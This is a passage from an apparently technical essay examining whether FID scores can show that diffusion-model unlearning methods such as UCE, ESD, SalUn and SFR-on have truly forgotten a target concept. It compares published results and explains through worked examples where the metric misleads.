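FID can't by itself show that an edited model has forgotten the target. Unrelated prompts don't mention the target, so the score on them barely depends on whether the model can still draw it. On target prompts, FID measures how much the images have changed, but not whether the target is still in them.

### A low score on unrelated prompts

An unedited model has the best possible original-model FID, which Moon and colleagues list as 0.000. Yet the model still generates the target concept as often as ever.

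Real-image FID is no better as a sign of forgetting. In the same benchmark, UCE's score hardly changes from one kind of target to the next, while its success at removing the target varies from almost complete to almost none:

| Kind of target | Real-image FID after UCE | Images with the target, original model | Images with the target, after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 13.706 | 62.8% | 0.1% |
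| Characters | 14.066 | 68.3% | 3.4% |
| Artists' styles | 13.561 | 63.8% | 36.3% |
| Unsafe content | 13.954 | 64.7% | 60.3% |

The FIDs for celebrities and unsafe content differ by only 0.25. UCE's FID is best for artists' styles and worst for characters, but it removes characters much more effectively than styles.

For unsafe content, UCE has the lowest FID of all seven methods. Receler has a higher FID, 15.882, but it reduces the share of images that contain the target to 27.2 percent. These figures average nudity, violence and disturbing images, so they don't show how UCE does on nudity alone. On I2P, an older set of prompts for inappropriate content, the detector flags 35.6 percent of images from UCE, slightly more than the 33.9 percent it flags from the original model.

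A weak edit can score well because it changes little. Averaged over the four kinds of target, UCE and Concept Ablation rank first and second for image quality, but sixth and seventh for removing the target.

Schioppa and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tried to remove cats from their own generator. They chose 128 prompts for which the original model drew cats, and a classifier then looked for cats in the edited models' images:

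| Model | FID | Images still classified as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.21 | 100% |
| EraseDiff | 8.3 | 88.24% |
| Saddle | 11.3 | 0.64% |
| OVW | 11.3 | 9.1% |
| Selective Amnesia | 20.8 | 0.25% |
| ESD | 23.1 | 47.57% |
| SalUn | 24.0 | 47.27% |
| NegGrad | 101.0 | 48.88% |

EraseDiff has the best FID but forgot the least. NegGrad, which reverses the training on cat images, has by far the worst FID, yet nearly half of its images still show cats. ESD and SalUn produce about as many cat images as NegGrad, with roughly a quarter of its FID.

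If some of the FID prompts ask for cats, successfully forgetting cats may even have worsened the FID scores of Saddle, OVW and Selective Amnesia. EraseDiff would largely avoid this penalty because it failed to forget cats.

EraseDiff also did badly in a CIFAR-10 test by Zheng and colleagues. When they used it to remove cats, the resulting model's FID on the other nine classes was 8.88, better than the 10.84 of a model retrained without cats. But 72.44 percent of the images it generated for the label "cat" still showed cats. They say they couldn't fully reproduce the results in the EraseDiff paper, so the method may do better with other settings.

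A high FID on the classes to be kept doesn't imply forgetting either. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, removed single ImageNet classes from DiT, a diffusion model built on the transformer architecture. They compared their own method, SFR-on, with SalUn and Selective Amnesia. Their results include every combination of low and high FID with success and failure at forgetting:

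| Method | Target class | FID on the remaining classes | Images still classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-on | Cockatoo | 13.59 | 0% |
| SalUn | Cockatoo | 18.47 | 91.21% |
| Selective Amnesia | Cockatoo | 348.75 | 0% |
| SalUn | Arctic fox | 408.07 | 45.90% |

The last row is the least certain, because classifiers can be unreliable on badly damaged images and might label a pale smear as an Arctic fox. The cockatoo rows are less affected by this problem, and SalUn's low FID there doesn't reveal that the bird still appears in nine out of ten images.

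### A high score on target prompts

If a model stops drawing Snoopy, its images for Snoopy prompts must change, so their FID against the original model's images should rise. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reasons in the reverse direction and treats a high FID on target prompts as a sign of better unlearning. Its results table marks higher FID as better for the target concept and lower FID as better for the concepts to be kept.

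The unlearning method EUPMU limits how much each training step may harm the model's other images. On Snoopy prompts its FID is 167.66, compared with 139.47 for ESD and 139.31 for Concept Ablation. Its developers take the higher FID to mean that EUPMU has forgotten Snoopy most thoroughly.

The trouble is that FID ignores the direction of a change. Suppose that one feature responds to Snoopy's face and another to film grain. The original model's images average 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and an edit leaves the spreads and correlations unchanged. Four edited models could then get these scores:

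| What the edited model draws for "Snoopy" | Face feature | Grain feature | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snoopy with heavy grain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An ordinary dog with heavy grain | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The grainy Snoopy scores as well as the clean dog, although the model that drew it has forgotten nothing. The grainy dog scores best, so a method can appear to forget more by also damaging the image. Pure noise would probably score higher still. A model that returns noise has at least stopped drawing Snoopy, but FID can't distinguish noise from a badly distorted Snoopy.

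Real scores have the same ambiguity. After Zhou and colleagues used ESD to remove Snoopy and Mickey, SpongeBob's FID was 123.11, which counted as damage because SpongeBob was meant to be kept. After they used Concept Ablation to remove Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob, SpongeBob's FID was 125.04, which counted as forgetting. In the ESD test, CLIP still matched 68.88 percent of the images to SpongeBob. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Pikachu had a similar FID, but its CLIP score rose.

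Sampling error may also account for some of a high score. Researchers can check this by comparing two runs of the original model, as described earlier.

### Do the CLIP measures settle it?

Besides FID, Zhou and colleagues report the CLIP score and CLIP accuracy, the share of images that CLIP matches to the target rather than to a replacement, such as "dog" for Snoopy. On Snoopy, the CLIP score supports their conclusion, falling from 74.48 for the original model to 49.27 for ESD and 44.9 for EUPMU.

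FID and CLIP accuracy don't always agree, though. After Van Gogh is removed, EUPMU has the highest FID, 228.75, but only the second-best CLIP accuracy, because CLIP still matches 33.0 percent of images to Van Gogh. In the same test, ESD and SPM have almost equal CLIP scores, 51.85 and 51.7, but their FIDs are 179.17 and 198.43.

Other results for removed concepts also show how loosely FID tracks CLIP accuracy:

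| Removed concept | Method | FID on target prompts | Images CLIP still matches to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | ESD | 147.39 | 34.88% |
| SpongeBob | SPM | 154.65 | 63.88% |
| Rembrandt | SPM | 269.27 | 0.22% |
| Rembrandt | EUPMU | 274.82 | 0.48% |

SPM's SpongeBob has a higher FID than ESD's Snoopy, yet CLIP still recognises SpongeBob in nearly two thirds of the images. FIDs for different characters may not be comparable, which is another reason a score above 150 can't by itself show forgetting. The disagreement on Rembrandt is too small to matter, since both methods have almost eliminated the style according to CLIP.

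The evidence that EUPMU forgets well comes mostly from the CLIP measures, and FID adds little to it. CLIP accuracy also has a weakness, because it forces every image into one of two categories, so a picture of noise has to count as either Snoopy or a dog.

A concept detector with a "neither" option tests forgetting more directly. Zhou and colleagues use a classifier when they remove ten ImageNet classes, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion. Forget-Me-Not has a slightly better average FID than ESD in that test (1.27 compared with 1.46, where lower is better), but the classifier still detects the target in 59.76 percent of Forget-Me-Not's images, compared with 1.09 percent of ESD's.

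### What a score near zero rules out

On target prompts, a very low FID between the edited and original models' images is much more informative than a high one. If the original model draws Snoopy for these prompts and the edited model's images have nearly the same feature means and covariances, the edited model almost certainly still draws Snoopy.

The earlier calculation for partial damage gives a rough limit on how much the model can have forgotten. Suppose that the edit replaces the target in a share $p$ of the images, that the features of those images move by $d$ on average, and that the other images stay the same. The mean term is then $p^2\|d\|^2$, and the covariance term can only add to it, so

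$$p \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{FID}}{\|d\|^2}}$$

If the original model's Snoopys and its ordinary dogs differ by a squared distance of 100, an FID of 1 means that the edited model replaced Snoopy with an ordinary dog in at most 10 percent of the images. An FID of 25 raises the limit to 50 percent. At an FID of 100 or more, the formula sets no limit, and the score doesn't show whether the change removed Snoopy or only blurred him.

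Sampling error usually raises FID, which loosens the limit but doesn't invalidate it. More worryingly, the other images may also change and partly cancel the shift in the mean.

The argument also depends on the prompts. For those written by Moon and colleagues, the original model draws the target in 62.8 to 68.3 percent of images on average, so forgetting the target would change many of them. The argument fails for prompts that describe an actor without naming them, because two models that both fail to draw the actor can have an FID near 0 between their images.

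With suitable prompts, a score near 0 is in practice strong evidence that the model has not forgotten the target, though it is not proof. Chen's noise-like images had a lower FID than real photographs because Chen had optimised them for it, but unlearning methods don't optimise their images this way. A high score is not comparably strong evidence that the model has forgotten the target.

### FID to a replacement or to the remaining data

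A more informative reference set would show what the edited model should generate instead. If the method is supposed to turn Snoopy into an ordinary dog, researchers could compare the edited model's images for "Snoopy" with the original model's images for "dog". Noise and distorted Snoopys would both produce a high FID, and a low FID would mean the replacement had mostly worked.

This is harder when the replacement resembles the target. Suppose Grumpy Cat differs from ordinary cats by a squared distance of 20, and the images have a standard deviation of 5 in that direction. A model that still drew Grumpy Cat in a quarter of its images would have an FID of only about 1.4 against ordinary cats. The comparison also makes little sense for methods such as ESD, which push the model away from the target without choosing a substitute. The resulting model could forget Snoopy completely and still have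 a high FID because its images don't look like dogs.

In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose DiMUM, a method that depends entirely on replacement. It trains the model on images of something else paired with the target's name. On CIFAR-10, for instance, it teaches the model to draw birds for the label "automobile". They could have measured the FID between these birds and the model's usual ones, but they don't report it.

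Instead, they compute FID between the edited model's images and the data to be kept. For CIFAR-10, they leave the target class out of the calculation. After automobiles are removed, DiMUM scores 16.71, SalUn 17.92 and SFR-on 39.07. None of the three models generates any automobiles, so the differences in FID come from the other images. SFR-on's images became unrecognisable shortly after 2,000 training steps. Huang and colleagues used only 50 steps for the same method on CIFAR-10, so excessive training may be the cause, unless the two papers count steps differently.

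Yuan and colleagues also removed Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion trained on UnlearnCanvas. They counted an image as Van Gogh if the style was among a classifier's top three guesses:

| Method | FID after 1,000 steps | FID after 2,000 steps | FID after 5,000 steps | Van Gogh images at the three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMUM | 42.71 | 40.93 | 48.07 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| SalUn | 43.08 | 41.05 | 41.00 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
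| Scissorhands | 48.99 | 45.72 | 44.16 | 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Concept Ablation | 52.39 | 56.82 | 70.45 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| ESD | 69.32 | 67.38 | 70.84 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| EDiff | 71.27 | 62.69 | 54.48 | 2%, 1%, 0% |

Concept Ablation's FID rises by 18 points as training continues, although the style was already gone at the first check. EDiff's FID falls by almost 17 points, while the share of Van Gogh images drops by only two percentage points. The table doesn't give an FID for the original model, so it isn't clear how much of each score is due to damage from unlearning.

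Including the target prompts in the calculation would help only slightly. In the earlier example, one unwanted class making up 10 percent of the images added 1.69 to the score. SalUn's FID exceeds DiMUM's by 1.21 to 4.03 across five CIFAR-10 targets, so a complete failure to forget could easily be mistaken for an ordinary difference in quality.

The classifier is far more informative than FID. It found no automobiles in 1,000 images, so if its labels are right, the true rate is very probably below 0.3 percent. But a concept that no longer appears in ordinary outputs may still be in the weights.

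### A retrained model as the reference

Computing FID against a model retrained without horses addresses both main problems with using the original model as the reference on target prompts. The score should rise if the edited model still produces horses, and also if it produces noise, unless the retrained model produces noise too. This method also doesn't require choosing a replacement for horses.

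Zheng and colleagues use this comparison on CIFAR-10 for all ten classes, including the one to be forgotten. They also report the usual FID against real images of the other nine classes. These are the results for two of their five targets:

| Method | Images still showing cats | FID on other classes | Retrained-model FID | Images still showing trucks | FID on other classes | Retrained-model FID |
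|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | 14.20% | 21.34 | 32.54 | 0% | 29.04 | 35.79 |
| SalUn | 1.40% | 20.29 | 6.88 | 0.80% | 20.45 | 3.59 |
| SFR-on | 7.40% | 18.44 | 41.68 | 0% | 20.61 | 42.70 |
| Semi-parametric model | 0.78% | 7.65 | 1.85 | 0.42% | 7.68 | 1.97 |

When trucks are the forgotten class, SFR-on's retrained-model FID is about twelve times SalUn's, although the two methods do almost equally well on the usual measures. Their FIDs on the other classes differ by 0.16, and both have nearly eliminated trucks. Zheng and colleagues attribute retrained-model FIDs above 30 to methods that degrade the images for the forgotten class instead of making them resemble the retrained model's.

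Huang and colleagues' example images support this explanation for Selective Amnesia, which produces noise for "cat" while the retrained model produces clean pictures without a recognisable cat. Huang and colleagues judge from their examples that SFR-on matches the retrained model best, but in Zheng and colleagues' scores SalUn is much closer to it than SFR-on is.

Different training runs could explain the disagreement. For the three older methods, Zheng and colleagues give exactly the same figures as Huang and colleagues for remaining targets and for FID on the other classes. Zheng and colleagues may have copied these figures and trained new models to compute the retrained-model FID, in which case the columns of the table don't all describe the same models.

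Selective Amnesia's result for horses makes this more likely. Its retrained-model FID is 477.61, but its FID on the other nine classes is only 21.13. These scores are almost impossible to reconcile for a single model. An FID for all classes can't exceed the weighted average of the FIDs for its parts, because matching images within each part is one of the allowed pairings:

$$\mathrm{FID}_{\text{all}} \le 0.1\,\mathrm{FID}_{\text{horse}} + 0.9\,\mathrm{FID}_{\text{rest}}$$

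The retrained model has an FID of 10.00 against the same photographs of the other classes, so by the triangle inequality, $\mathrm{FID}_{\text{rest}}$ is at most $(\sqrt{21.13} + \sqrt{10.00})^2$, or about 60. The horse images would need an FID of more than 4,200 to bring the total to 477.61. That is nearly 14 times the score of EraseDiff's ruined Stable Diffusion in the nudity test, so a failed run or a misplaced decimal point seems much more plausible.

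### Deleting training images from a semi-parametric model

The best retrained-model FIDs come from Zheng and colleagues' own semi-parametric models, which use training images as input each time they generate a picture. When someone asks for a cat, the network looks up patches from cat photographs and combines them with information stored in its weights. To make it forget cats, the researchers replace the cat photographs with images of another class, such as airplanes. The replacement takes less than a second and leaves the weights unchanged.

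Across the five targets, these models are very close to retrained versions of the same design, with FIDs between 1.80 and 1.97. With 5,000 images for each of the ten classes, sampling error alone could contribute 1.1 to 1.6 points if the seeds differ, judging by the earlier comparisons of real photographs.

However, the low scores may partly result from the experimental setup. A retrained semi-parametric model also needs images as input when the user asks for a cat. If the researchers give it the same airplanes as the edited model, both will generate airplanes. The result is good evidence that deletion resembles retraining in this model design, but not that deletion would work for Stable Diffusion, which has no set of photographs to delete from.

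### How a retrained-model FID can miss a failure

One of Zheng and colleagues' control experiments reveals a more general weakness. They normally shuffle the class labels during training, so that the network can't memorise which label means "dog" and has to rely on the photographs. Without this shuffling, the models often kept drawing the forgotten class:

| Target | Shuffled labels: images still showing the target | Retrained-model FID | Unshuffled labels: images still showing the target | Retrained-model FID |
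|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.78% | 1.85 | 3.87% | 5.08 |
| Dog | 0.18% | 1.80 | 83.83% | 3.39 |
| Horse | 0.24% | 1.90 | 61.05% | 3.87 |

Without shuffling, the model that still draws dogs most of the time scores better than the one that has almost completely forgotten cats. It also scores better than SalUn, which removed every dog but has a retrained-model FID of 6.93, though this comparison is less exact because SalUn's reference is a retrained model of a different design.

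A low retrained-model FID over all classes can't replace a check for dogs, mainly because dogs account for only a tenth of the images. Differences between the models' other images can easily affect the score more than a failure to forget dogs. Even so, this version of FID comes closer than the others to measuring successful unlearning.

Computing the score only for the forgotten class would remove the dilution, but with 5,000 images, sampling error could add between 11 and 16 points. Researchers would also need to know how much two retrained models differ. Neither has learned what the label "dog" means, so they may generate quite different images for it. An edited model shouldn't be penalized for a difference that also occurs between two perfect references.

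### The cost of retraining and its substitutes

Retraining the ordinary CIFAR-10 generator took Zheng and colleagues about 40 hours, and retraining the semi-parametric one took about 25. SalUn's edit took eight minutes, and SFR-on's took 24 seconds. Retraining the ordinary generator to make reference models for five targets would take about 200 hours, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

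Substitutes for retraining can change what counts as success. Huang and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain DiT on ImageNet, so they fed random latents to its image decoder and treated the resulting noise as the ideal output for the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, where they did retrain, the retrained model produced clean images, and they criticised Selective Amnesia for producing noise. An edit that produces noise would therefore pass their ImageNet test but fail the CIFAR-10 one.

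Resemblance to a retrained model is also an imperfect measure of forgetting. A blank grey image for "Snoopy" would satisfy someone who only wanted the character gone, but it would score badly if the retrained model drew an ordinary dog. A retrained model may also still be able to produce a nude, as mentioned earlier. An edited model that matched it perfectly would have an FID of 0 and could still draw what the edit was meant to prevent.
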